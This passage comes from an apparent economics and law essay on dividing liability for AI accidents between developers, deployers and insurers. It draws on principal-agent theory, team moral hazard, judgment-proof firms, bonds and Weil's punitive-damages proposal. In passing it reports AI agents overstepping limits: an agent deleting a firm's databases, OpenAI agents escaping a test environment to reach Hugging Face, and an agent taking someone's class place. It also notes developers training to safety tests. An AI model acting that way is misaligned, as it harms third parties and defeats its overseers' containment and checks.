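Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, use Coase's argument to conclude that AI providers and users should divide liability by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified their rights. This is sensible advice for parties that can bargain with each other, but it doesn't help a stranger, who takes no part in the negotiation. Gabison and Xian also discuss an alternative theory that doesn't require the victim to bargain, because it assigns liability to whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost.

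Coase's argument can also fail inside a contract. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, model agents who work on a project one after another, share information that their principal lacks, and can collude. Limits on what the agents can pay prevent the Coase theorem from applying, so how they divide the gains affects how well they do the work. A developer and a deployer also work in sequence, and often know things about a system that the customer doesn't.

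One way to test whether a contract could place the loss on the party in control is to try to list, before deployment, everyone who could lose from a failure. A firm that uses an AI system to search its own documents can usually do this. A hospital can list its patients, but they can't negotiate over its software. OpenAI could not have listed Hugging Face before its test of hacking ability, because it never meant the test to reach Hugging Face. If people on the list can't bargain, the firm's incentive to protect them depends on how much of their loss they could recover in court. A firm that expects to pay for 30% of the harm to strangers has 30% of the right incentive to prevent that harm, however good its contracts with other firms are.

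### Care that nobody can prove

Most parties do not bear the whole loss, and sometimes they shouldn't. A small deployer might pay well above the expected loss to avoid a slight chance of ruin. But sharing the loss creates moral hazard, and whoever shares it may not be able to see how much care the deployer takes.

Holmström gives a formula for the best compromise in a simple case, where a principal pays an agent a fixed sum plus a share α of the result:

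α = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²*c*″).

Here *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the variance in the result that the agent doesn't control, and *c*″ is how quickly the cost of each extra unit of effort rises. If the product *r*σ²*c*″ is 0, the agent should bear everything. If it is 1, the agent should bear half, and if it is 4, a fifth.

A family firm that could be ruined by one accident has a high *r*. A large developer's shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so its *r* is probably low. This difference favours putting more of the loss on the developer, to the extent that the developer controls the risk. However, the family firm takes less care as its share of the loss shrinks.

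Better evidence about care can lower that price. Holmström's 1979 informativeness principle is that a contract should use an extra signal only if it adds information about what the agent did. In his example of burglary insurance, good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. The policyholder should therefore pay the same deductible after any break-in, and the insurer should pay for the rest of the loss. Varying the deductible with the size of the loss would not encourage better locks, because that size depends on luck.

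Fixed payments in AI contracts are partly defensible. If a developer's testing affects how often an AI agent deletes a database but not how valuable the database is, the developer could owe a fixed amount for each deletion, equal to the average loss. A payment of a year's fees is also roughly fixed, but it may be a tiny fraction of the average loss. If the developer also controls how quickly the agent stops after an error, the developer's payment should rise with the damage.

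How well outsiders can observe the care taken with AI is disputed. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that a company may lack the knowledge to tell whether an external engineer followed safety standards. AI agents are even harder to monitor because they can act very fast and on a very large scale. The quality of their work, such as the business decisions in running an online shop, may also be hard to judge.

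Desai and Riedl reply that software allows better monitoring than is possible with people. They want technical limits to provide much of the control that incentives and penalties provide over a human agent. Many AI agents act through APIs, which let one program request a service from another, and whoever runs the second program can restrict which requests it accepts.

The argument is stronger for a deployer's care than for a developer's. Records can show whether the deployer gave an AI agent permission to delete a production database or made a backup the night before. They are much weaker evidence of whether the developer should have trained the model differently. A practical test is whether an expert given the complete records after an accident could tell a careful firm from a careless one. If not, a clause requiring "reasonable care" will have little effect.

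### When payment rewards the wrong thing

Tying a party's pay to only the part of its work that can be measured can be worse than paying it a fixed amount. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives. Holmström's lecture gives the example of a worker whose sales are easy to count but whose effect on the firm's reputation is hard to measure. If both compete for the worker's time, a commission on sales draws effort away from reputation. The best commission is zero if attention to reputation is essential, time spent on sales comes entirely out of time spent on reputation, and the employer has no measure of reputation at all.

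He thinks something similar probably contributed to the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration was easy to measure, but it was harder to monitor whether staff followed every safety rule. People under pressure are tempted to put off repairing a backup system because a short delay seems to carry little risk at the time.

An AI contract has this problem if payment depends on speed or volume while safety depends on work that slows the system down. For example, an insurer might pay a vendor for each claim the vendor's AI agent processes. Every check that sends a doubtful claim to a person then costs the vendor money. A flat monthly fee would remove the pressure to skip these checks without requiring the insurer to measure their quality.

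Adding a safety score to the contract may not help, because the vendor can raise its score without improving safety. Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales daily, and some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. Holmström cites an estimate that these accounts earned the bank $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and the damage to its reputation was far greater. A developer that must reach a set score on a published safety test is similarly tempted to train its model for that test.

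Firms have other ways to get careful work from their employees. Holmström notes that most employees receive fixed pay and firms direct them through job design and rules. Contracts between firms can also set rules, such as one that prohibits giving any AI agent write access to the only copy of a database. Compliance with that rule is easier to check than a promise to be careful.

### Events the contract does not mention

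Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify whether any platform will do, when the agent should ask for consent or whether it can delegate the work. Gabison and Xian observe that writing instructions to anticipate every situation would be impossibly costly.

Contracts between people also have gaps, but law and custom fill many of them. An office manager told to cut costs knows not to sell the fire extinguishers. An AI agent may not infer this, and a court that fills the gap a year later cannot change what the agent did.

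Incompleteness is less of a problem for deciding who pays. The clause "The vendor pays for all losses that its system causes" covers accidents that nobody has imagined, although the parties may still argue about causation. Settling in advance what the parties should do when circumstances change is much harder. For example, the developer may release an update halfway through the year, or a researcher may find a flaw that makes it prudent to switch the system off during the busiest week.

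Grossman and Hart's residual rights of control are the rights to decide what a contract leaves open. Whoever holds them may decide differently from the party that would bear the loss. This is a risk when a contract lets the developer change the model at will but leaves the deployer liable for the results. The parties could give the deployer the right to delay an update and keep using the old version, or they could make the developer pay for failures that follow an update it insisted on. When the matters left open concern public safety, the same reasoning can support public ownership.

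Neither repair works if the parties have to renegotiate during an accident, so someone must already have the authority to stop the AI agent. The contract should name that person and specify who pays for the interruption. Otherwise, an employee who suspects a fault may leave the system running because a false alarm would be expensive.

### Two parties control the risk

In the cases so far, one party has controlled the risk, but in most deployments both the developer and the deployer can make an accident less likely. Suppose that there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs strangers $1 billion, and that the law makes the two firms together pay all of it. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Each firm can spend *x* million dollars on care, which reduces the expected loss by 4√*x* million. A firm that spends $1 million reduces the expected loss by $4 million, but it must spend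 $4 million to reduce it by $8 million.

A firm that bears the whole loss chooses *x* to maximise 4√*x* − *x*, so it spends $4 million. If both firms did this, together they would spend $8 million and reduce the expected loss by $16 million, for a net gain of $8 million. The chance of an accident would fall to 0.4%.

If each firm bears half the loss, it maximises 2√*x* − *x* instead and spends only $1 million. Together the firms spend $2 million and reduce the expected loss by $8 million. The net gain falls to $6 million, and the chance of an accident is 1.2%, three times as high as it should be. Each firm stops at $1 million because half the benefit of any further spending would go to the other firm.

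Dividing the loss unequally does not solve the problem. A firm that bears a share *s* of the loss spends 4*s*² million, which gives the following results in millions of dollars a year.

| Who pays after an accident | Developer's care | Deployer's care | Expected loss that remains | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays half | 1 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Developer pays 75%, deployer 25% | 2.25 | 0.25 | 12 | 5.5 |
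| Developer pays everything | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Each pays the full $1 billion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

With this formula, every division of the $1 billion leaves the same expected loss, but a lopsided one wastes money. If the developer pays everything, it buys expensive precautions while the deployer neglects cheap ones. Making one party the sole residual bearer is ideal when that party alone controls the risk, but here it is the worst choice in the table.

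This is an instance of a theorem that Holmström proved in 1982 about teams whose members can see their total output but not each other's effort. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) fills in the details of the proof. For effort to be efficient, each member has to gain a full dollar whenever the team's output rises by a dollar. But if the members divide the output among themselves, their gains from an extra dollar can add up to only one dollar. With two or more members, these conditions cannot both hold.

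That argument covers only sharing rules that change smoothly with output, but Border's fuller proof shows that rules with sudden jumps, such as a large penalty for missing a target, do no better. When output falls a little short, nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to punish every member enough to deter that member from slacking. In a team of *n*, the punishments must add up to about *n* times the shortfall, but if the members share out everything they produce, their total income can fall only by the shortfall itself.

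*Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* looked for this effect in the payroll records of a copper mine that paid team bonuses. It estimated how far the mine's profits fell short of what they could have been with full information. It attributed two-thirds of the shortfall to incentive problems and free-riding within the teams, and the rest to the form of the bonus contract. The estimate depends on its model, and miners on a shift are very different from a developer and a hospital. But the result suggests that the team problem can be large in practice, even among people who probably knew each other quite well.

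We can recognise a team problem by asking what each party could have done to prevent the accident. When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's databases, several of the firms involved could plausibly have done something to prevent it. OpenAI's July test was simpler, because OpenAI both built and ran the system. A merger between developer and deployer would solve the team problem in the same way, by putting both kinds of care under one owner, but few developers want to run a deployer's business, such as a hospital.

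### Who receives the second payment

Making both firms pay in full restores their incentives. After an accident that causes $1 billion in losses, the developer and the deployer would each pay $1 billion. The victims need only $1 billion, so someone else must receive the rest. If the firms got it back, they would again be splitting a single loss.

A contract between the two firms can't achieve this by itself. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains that once a team's output falls short, all its members would want to cancel the agreement and share what they have. In the AI example, the firms would save $1 billion by cancelling the extra payment after an accident, and each would know this beforehand. An outsider entitled to the money would refuse to let them cancel the payment.

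In principle, the outsider could be a private investor rather than the state. Border's version of the repair works even if the team throws the money away. The investor could buy the right to the extra payment in advance. If both firms take full care, that right has an expected value of $4 million a year. Suppose the investor pays each firm $2 million for it. Each firm then spends $4 million on care, expects to pay $4 million for accidents and receives $2 million, for a total cost of $6 million. If the firms split the loss instead, each would spend $1 million on care and expect to pay $6 million for accidents. Each firm is therefore $1 million better off with the investor.

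This investor makes $1 billion if there is an accident. Rasmusen warns that an outsider in this position has an interest in the team's failure. The investor could secretly offer the developer $5 million to take no care. The developer would save $4 million on care and expect to pay $8 million more for accidents, so with the bribe it would gain $1 million. The investor would expect to receive $8 million more and would gain $3 million after paying the bribe. The deployer would expect to lose $8 million despite doing nothing wrong.

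A charity might be less willing to sabotage the system, but it would be unlikely to pay $4 million for the right. Without the advance payment, each firm's expected cost would be $8 million, more than the $7 million it faces when they split the loss, so the firms would have no reason to sign.

The state can impose the extra payment without the firms' consent, through a fine on top of damages. The money goes to the treasury, which is a drawback for victims but makes the fine useful here. I don't think this shows that the state is the only possible outsider, but it has a real advantage over a private one. However, officials may decide not to fine an important company, and a government that relies on income from fines may become less interested in prevention. Whoever collects the money, each firm would need access to $1 billion instead of $500 million.

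Rasmusen shows that members who dislike risk can avoid using an outsider by holding a lottery after a failure. The developer and deployer could toss a coin to decide which of them pays the whole $1 billion. A firm that fears this gamble more than a guaranteed bill for $500 million will take more care. The lottery can restore fully efficient effort if the members are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose.

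Rasmusen's lottery seems a poor model for AI accidents. In the main model, output depends only on effort, so nobody has to hold the lottery if everyone behaves well. But an AI accident can happen after both firms have taken every sensible precaution, and the lottery would then ruin a careful firm. Large companies may also be too tolerant of risk for the scheme to work.

A contract could work better if it used partial evidence about care. Rasmusen notes that even risk-neutral members can sometimes reach the efficient result without an outsider if they observe each other's effort imperfectly, for example by giving the entire output to the member who seems to have come closest to the right effort. A contract could similarly charge a loss to the firm with the worse safety record. A firm that cut back on care would then make an accident more likely and also be more likely to pay for it. This depends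 on blame following care reasonably closely, and the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment did not always match blame to care.

### Reputation, warranties and certification

The models above mostly treat a contract as a single deal, which understates the case for private ordering. A vendor that wants the customer's business next year has a reason to be careful even if this year's contract is badly written.

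*Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In each of many rounds, a principal chooses one of several agents, such as fund managers competing to invest a college's endowment. The principal sees the chosen agent's results but not its effort. The principal selects agents by a rule under which better results can only improve an agent's chance of future work. In the equilibria the paper studies, competition leads agents to work at least as hard as they would with a guaranteed contract for every round.

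The paper's strongest result concerns contracts under which the agent never has to pay the principal. Such contracts normally weaken incentives because the agent doesn't share in the losses. But if the principal uses a suitable rule for selecting agents, it does almost as well over many rounds as if it had picked the best agent at the start and made that agent share the losses. A customer could therefore get careful work from a vendor that refuses to accept much liability, as long as the customer can easily switch to another vendor.

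The result is theoretical and relies on the principal learning from many rounds, which is realistic for an AI agent that answers thousands of customer queries a week. With rare disasters, the principal would gain experience too slowly. In the $1 billion example, two careful firms have a 96% chance of going ten years without an accident, while two firms that split the loss and take too little care have an 89% chance. After ten years without an accident, a customer would have learned very little about which pair it had hired.

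Warranties can help customers identify careful vendors sooner. A vendor that backs up the booking firm's records daily would expect to pay $10,000 a year under a full warranty, while one that makes no backups would expect to pay $50,000. If the careful vendor charges $20,000 for backups and warranty together, the careless one can't match that price without losing money. The offer is then evidence of care, provided the vendor could pay a claim. A vendor that refuses to offer a warranty may be careless, or it may not know how often its system fails.

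Certification helps when customers can't judge precautions themselves. An independent expert can inspect a vendor's backups and permissions once, and every customer can use the result. But the certifier needs a reason to be strict. If vendors choose and pay their own certifiers, a lenient one will attract more business until a failure damages its reputation.

These remedies can work quite well together for ordinary business losses. If a scheduling tool makes frequent small errors, its customers will notice, complain and switch, and they may never need to enforce the contract. People outside the contract can't switch because they aren't customers, and their complaints can hurt the firm's reputation only if its customers care about what happens to them.

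### When both parties gain at someone else's expense

Principal-agent analysis studies how a principal can get an agent to do what the principal wants. In Holmström's basic model, the principal maximises its own payoff, subject to the constraints that the agent is willing to accept the contract and prefers the effort the principal wants. The model leaves out losses to third parties unless the law makes the principal or the agent pay for them.

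Better contracts can therefore make strangers less safe. Suppose a vendor and a deployer could save $300,000 a year by removing human approval from an AI agent's decisions, but this would add $500,000 to the expected losses of people who can't sue. A contract that divides the savings fairly and lets each firm monitor the other makes this change easier to agree on. Strangers can be harmed even when there is no conflict between principal and agent. If the allegation about the Australian's fitness class is true, his AI agent got him exactly what he asked for, and someone else lost their place in the class.

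The analysis also assumes that the agent responds to incentives. Contracts can create incentives for a developer's managers or a deployer's engineers, but not for the AI system. Kolt adds that incentives address a lack of motivation, whereas AI agents often fail because they lack competence. A customer-service system that gives wrong information about an unfamiliar case would not do better if it had more at stake.

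The incentive relies on people making the system more competent or limiting what it does, and sometimes they may not know how. In the benchmark, *p*(*e*) then hardly falls however much the firm spends. A firm that bears the whole loss can still avoid it by not deploying the system. If a deployment would bring in $10 million a year but cost $12 million in expected losses and precautions, the firm won't go ahead. If strangers bear $5 million of those losses, the firm's own costs fall to $7 million and it will deploy.

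## Compare the worst plausible loss with the assets behind it

A contract or a court can make the party in control liable for the full loss from an accident, but that party can't pay more than it has. If the worst plausible loss is larger than its assets, some victims would go unpaid, and the party has too little reason to prevent the accident.

### How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

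Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a firm behaves when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. A firm that could pay the whole loss *L* would minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, its annual spending on care plus the expected loss. But a firm with assets *W* can lose only *W*, so if it is risk-neutral it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*L*, *W*),

where min(*L*, *W*) is the smaller of the two amounts. Harm above *W* has no effect on its choice.

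For example, a developer might have $5 billion in assets and run a system that could cause a $20 billion accident. A safety measure would cut the annual probability of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. This is worth $100 million a year to society (0.5% of $20 billion) but only $25 million to the developer (0.5% of $5 billion). If the measure costs $60 million a year, the developer will refuse it, although society would gain a net $40 million a year.

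The developer could make the right choice with less than the full $20 billion. If it had more than $12 billion in assets, it would expect to save more than $60 million and would buy the measure. A measure that costs $90 million would also be worth buying for society, but the developer would buy it only if it had more than $18 billion.

The incentive is even weaker for precautions that limit the size of a disaster. Suppose an emergency stop would reduce the loss from $20 billion to $8 billion without making an accident less likely. If the annual probability of an accident is 1%, the stop would save society an expected $120 million a year, but it would save the developer nothing because the developer loses its $5 billion either way.

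Limited assets also affect whether a firm deploys a system at all. Suppose a system brings in $120 million a year and, without precautions, causes expected losses of $200 million a year, of which the developer expects to pay only $50 million. The developer will deploy it for an expected gain of $70 million a year, while society as a whole has an expected net loss of $80 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

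The liability rule makes some difference to whether a developer takes care. Suppose a court would regard the $60 million measure as reasonable care. Under negligence, a developer that buys it owes nothing after an accident, so it will buy the measure if it has more than $6 billion to lose. Under strict liability, the measure only halves the chance of having to pay, so the developer needs more than $12 billion to lose. A developer with $8 billion would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability. But under negligence, victims of the remaining accidents get nothing, and the developer has no reason to deploy the system less widely.

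A developer with $5 billion would refuse the measure under either rule. It would also have little reason to buy insurance, because full cover at a fair price would cost $200 million a year and save it only $50 million in expected losses. Shavell finds that even a risk-averse firm will buy no cover if its assets are below a critical level, which is one argument for compulsory insurance.

### Beard's qualification

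In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990), Beard pointed out that limited assets can also make care cheaper. If a firm pays for care in cash, victims cannot claim that cash after an accident. A firm with assets *W* that spends *x* on care therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)(*W* − *x*), where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, and the effective cost of its care is *x*(1 − *p*). A firm with a 40% chance of disaster gets a 40% discount on care and could even spend too much on it.

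Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this discount is tiny for rare disasters. In the example, the measure leaves a 0.5% chance of an accident, so its effective cost falls from $60 million to $59.7 million, while the developer still values it at only $25 million. The discount also does nothing for precautions that reduce the size of an accident instead of its probability.

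### Evidence from hazardous industries

A firm can choose how many of its assets to put at risk from liability claims. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that cause disease long after exposure. A company that expects claims for such diseases can hand the dangerous stage of production to a small separate firm, which may have no money or no longer exist when the victims fall ill.

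Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression analysis of small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, since small firms could have entered these sectors for other reasons, such as lower operating costs.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) provides a better test. It studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to buy a bond, which is another company's promise to pay if the producer does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the bond's price depended on the producer's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

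Starting in March 2002, the rule applied to each producer when its annual licence came up for renewal. The state regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare similar firms that came under the rule at different times.

Many small producers left the industry. In the rule's first year, the exit rate among firms that had been producing since before 1997 changed as follows.

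| Size of producer | Left in the year before | Left in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Output from the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5% as they came under the rule. Licence renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect on output, so renewal itself probably didn't cause the fall.

Before the rule, departing firms left about 16 orphan wells (unplugged wells with no owner to pay for sealing them) a month. Afterwards they left about three. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association reports that the improvement was among small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones.

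Some of this improvement came about because the producers with the worst records left and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. In Texas this seems to have been worthwhile, because the regulator's records showed that the remaining firms were cleaner. A bond requirement for AI developers could also reduce the number of small firms, but it would be harder to tell whether that was worthwhile, because AI developers have no comparable record of violations.

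Companies can also avoid clean-up costs by selling the assets that will create them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, examines sales of oil and gas wells in four US states between 1992 and 2023. A small buyer may be able to run an old well more cheaply. But it may also go bankrupt before it has to plug the well, which makes the well worth more to it than to a rich seller.

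NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that low-value wells tended to pass to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than those that had not. Transferred wells produced about as much as other wells, so the sales did not generally revive production.

An AI developer can use a liability cap and an indemnity from its customer to leave most of an accident's cost with the deployer, which may be a small company. The asset test should therefore consider the firm that would have to pay under the contracts, not just the richest firm in the chain.

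### Which AI developers could pay $20 billion

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether leading AI developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance that one company can buy. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from the insurance mandate the paper recommends.

Using finances from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay because each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Many of the start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors, unless the disaster scared them away. xAI seemed more likely to be able to pay because it had Elon Musk's backing and a supercomputer.

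These figures are now badly out of date for the two largest start-ups. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026), and Axios put OpenAI's at close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The table shows how long each company would take to earn $20 billion in revenue. It includes Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, as an example of a small developer.

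| Developer | Revenue per year | Time to earn $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 projection | $13 billion | 18 months |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | about $70 billion | 3½ months |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | about $2 billion | 10 years |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | over $65 billion | under 4 months |
| Cohere, May 2025 | about $100 million | 200 years |

AI developers spend much of their revenue on computing, so they couldn't put all of it toward a liability. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably survive a $20 billion liability if their customers and investors stayed. The same liability would bankrupt a developer of Cohere's size, even if that developer's revenue had doubled three times since May 2025. A $200 billion liability would be about three years' revenue for either OpenAI or Anthropic, and they probably couldn't pay it.

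The prospectus for a share offering would be much better evidence than press reports about revenue. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish audited accounts and describe its main risks and important lawsuits. The useful details for this test are its cash, the debts secured on its equipment, its insurance and any indemnities promised to customers. These details may appear late, because US rules allow a company to submit a draft confidentially and publish it as little as 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

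### Why market value is a poor guide

A developer's market value is usually far larger than the sum its victims could collect. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 2% of OpenAI. The valuation applies the price of that stake to the whole company, so it doesn't show that anyone would pay $1.4 trillion for all of it, especially in the week after a disaster.

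A company's market value mostly reflects expected future profits, which may fall after a disaster if customers leave or regulators suspend the product. Trout notes that start-ups' assets are largely software, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which lose much of their value in a bankruptcy. Employees can also leave for a rival, because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Shareholders have limited liability, so victims cannot claim from them what the company is unable to pay.

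Suppose investors value a developer at $100 billion. It has $8 billion in cash, and it also owns chips that it bought for $12 billion and that secure a $9 billion loan. It then causes an accident that costs the victims $20 billion, and it has to close. The chips sell for $6 billion, all of which goes to the lender, who is still owed $3 billion. The victims and the lender now have claims of $23 billion on $8 billion in cash. The victims receive about $7 billion, or 35 cents for every dollar they lost.

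People harmed by an AI developer might do better if a bankruptcy court kept the developer running and gave them shares in it. They would then have a claim on its future profits, but they would depend on its success.

Market value is a better guide to how much care the owners want to take. Trout criticises the basic judgment-proof model for ignoring future profits, which owners also lose if their company fails. The developer in the first example had $5 billion in assets, but if its owners would lose a business worth $30 billion, halving the 1% risk would be worth $150 million a year to them, and they would pay $60 million for the safety measure. They would expect to lose less if they thought the business would survive bankruptcy or the government would rescue it.

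Trout concludes that a shortage of assets is not the main reason AI developers take too little care. Trout guesses that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would not behave much differently if his company had to hold $20 billion in cash. The race for market share seems more important, because a start-up that falls behind may fail long before a rare disaster happens. That incentive is real even if Trout is wrong about the two men. A developer could therefore have enough assets to cover its worst plausible loss and still be careless.

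### Minimum assets, bonds and parent companies

The most direct fix is to exclude firms with too few assets at stake. A customer can demand minimum assets in a contract, but strangers must rely on the law to require them. Shavell's 2005 model covers individuals who differ in their assets and in how much they gain from a risky activity, though he expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms too. In the model, a minimum asset requirement excludes the poorest individuals, who would take the least care and are most likely to engage in the activity when they shouldn't.

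It also excludes some people whose activity is worthwhile. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected harm of only about $100,000. An owner who would willingly pay $100,000 for the right to operate may not have $2 million in assets.

The best asset requirement in the 2005 model is always lower than the possible harm, because letting in someone whose assets fall just short of that harm does very little damage, and some of the people let in this way will do something worthwhile. The damage is small because such a person has almost the right incentives.

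Requiring a developer to hold more assets can also cost more than it saves. To make the developer with $5 billion buy the safety measure, a regulator would have to require it to hold at least $7 billion more. If the developer had to keep this money in safe investments that earned 2 percentage points less than its other projects, it would lose $140 million a year, while the measure benefits society by only $40 million. The extra assets would also pay victims and encourage other precautions, but a regulator that already knows about the measure could require it directly at lower cost.

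Bonds are cheaper for the firm than an asset requirement because it doesn't have to hold the whole sum. They also protect victims from owners who meet an asset requirement to get a licence and then pay the money out to themselves. But someone has to choose the right amount. Regulators seem to have set many oil-well bonds too low, even though plugging a well has a typical cost of $20,000 to $180,000. Capital & Main, a news outlet, reports that cleaning up American states' wells would cost $151.3 billion if the job falls to government, according to the states' own data. An AI agent that can reach other companies' computers has no such standard clean-up cost.

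A bond therefore suits AI deployments where the possible loss is known and limited, such as an AI agent that handles payments up to a fixed total. Setting a bond would be much harder for a general-purpose model whose developer cannot list its uses.

Another option is to make a richer company liable too. A parent company can guarantee its subsidiary's debts by contract, or a court can sometimes hold the parent liable despite their legal separation. Shavell finds that this reduces risk if the richer company has assets at stake and can control what the poorer one does. It would work well when a technology group puts its riskiest AI system in a small subsidiary, but less well when the richer company is an investor with a minor stake and no say in safety.

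### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay some of the money before a catastrophe happens, while they still have it. Courts would award punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victim lost, when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for or insure.

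Suppose a flaw in a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million a year. The same flaw also causes two small accidents a year, each with $5 million in ordinary damages. If courts added $50 million in punitive damages to each award, the developer would pay an average of $100 million a year for the catastrophic risk. It would then have roughly the right incentive to fix the flaw, even if it could never pay $1 trillion.

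This is a clever solution to the shortage of assets, but it depends on accurate estimates of very small probabilities. The right addition is $500 million per accident if the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, but only $5 million if it is 1 in 100,000. A court would struggle to tell those two probabilities apart.

The method also requires small accidents that share a cause with the large one. A dangerous system that has never caused a small accident would incur no punitive damages. A developer could reduce the damages it owes by preventing the small accidents without fixing the underlying flaw, for example by blocking the command that led to the last lawsuit.

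Weil would also have to persuade American courts to award punitive damages without malicious or reckless conduct, which they normally require. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The $50 million awards in the example are ten times the ordinary damages.

Weil's proposal would fit the attack on Hugging Face well, because the damage was modest but OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their test environment. Hugging Face would still need to win an ordinary claim first, and it might not, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

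### Companies run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new type of company, the "A-corp", that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each official action would need a digital certificate identifying the company, so a victim could trace the action to a company with assets and to its human owners. The owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

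The paper argues that these companies would respond to liability even if the AI systems running them did not care about the law. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so they would avoid accidents that would deprive their company of either. They would also have reason to vet any other AI systems they trust with the company's assets. Badly run companies would lose their resources and disappear.

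This partly answers the objection that an AI system has nothing to lose. But the same formula would apply to an A-corp as to any other company. If it had $50 million in assets and could cause a $20 billion accident, the measure that halves the 1% risk would be worth only $250,000 a year to it. An A-corp that had nearly run out of money would have almost no reason to be careful.

A developer could also split its riskiest work among many A-corps with few assets, much as Ringleb and Wiggins suspected industrial firms had done with dangerous jobs. The owners' own liability would discourage this only when a victim could show that the owners should have prevented the accident.

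The proposal is therefore more promising for identifying who is responsible than for ensuring that they can pay. If lawmakers adopted it, they would need to set minimum assets for each A-corp according to the harm it could do, or require it to carry insurance.

### Losses that no sum can repair

Even a developer with unlimited assets could not compensate people killed by its system, though courts can award money to their families. Regulators can put a value on preventing a death, and at $10 million each, 10,000 deaths would count as a $100 billion loss. A figure like this is useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

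Sometimes there is no one to sue, because the company has dissolved or nobody can trace the AI agent to its operator. A developer that expects to escape liability this way will give the possible loss less weight, even if it is rich.

The extreme case is a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the courts. The developer would never pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the catastrophe. Its managers would die too, but each would bear only a tiny share of the total harm.

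Trout suggests that measures against lesser catastrophes would also reduce this risk to the extent that the two risks are correlated. Secure containment, for example, could prevent both a $20 billion cyberattack and something far worse. But a precaution that helps only against the worst case would save the developer nothing in damages, so someone would have to require it before deployment.

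## Test whether insurers can carry the loss and improve safety

When the worst plausible loss exceeds a firm's assets, an insurer may be able to pay the rest, because it collects premiums from many firms and only a few have accidents. Insurance could also make accidents rarer if insurers charge careful firms less and refuse to cover reckless ones. But an insurer can make a steady profit from a risk without making anyone safer, so we need separate evidence that insurers can cover the losses and that they improve safety.

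### What makes a risk insurable

Trout gives the usual conditions for a risk to be insurable. An insurer wants many similar policyholders whose losses don't depend on each other. The losses should be accidental, with a clear time, place, cause and amount. The insurer must be able to estimate how likely they are, and customers must be able to afford the premium. Few risks meet all these conditions perfectly, and how far a risk can fall short and still be insured depends a lot on the insurer's appetite for risk.

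Insurers have judged new risks by the same nine criteria for more than forty years. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), generative AI fails three of them outright and does poorly on most of the others. The maximum loss is too large, insurers don't know how often losses will occur, and they know much less about the risk than their customers do. An insurer often can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether it has safeguards.

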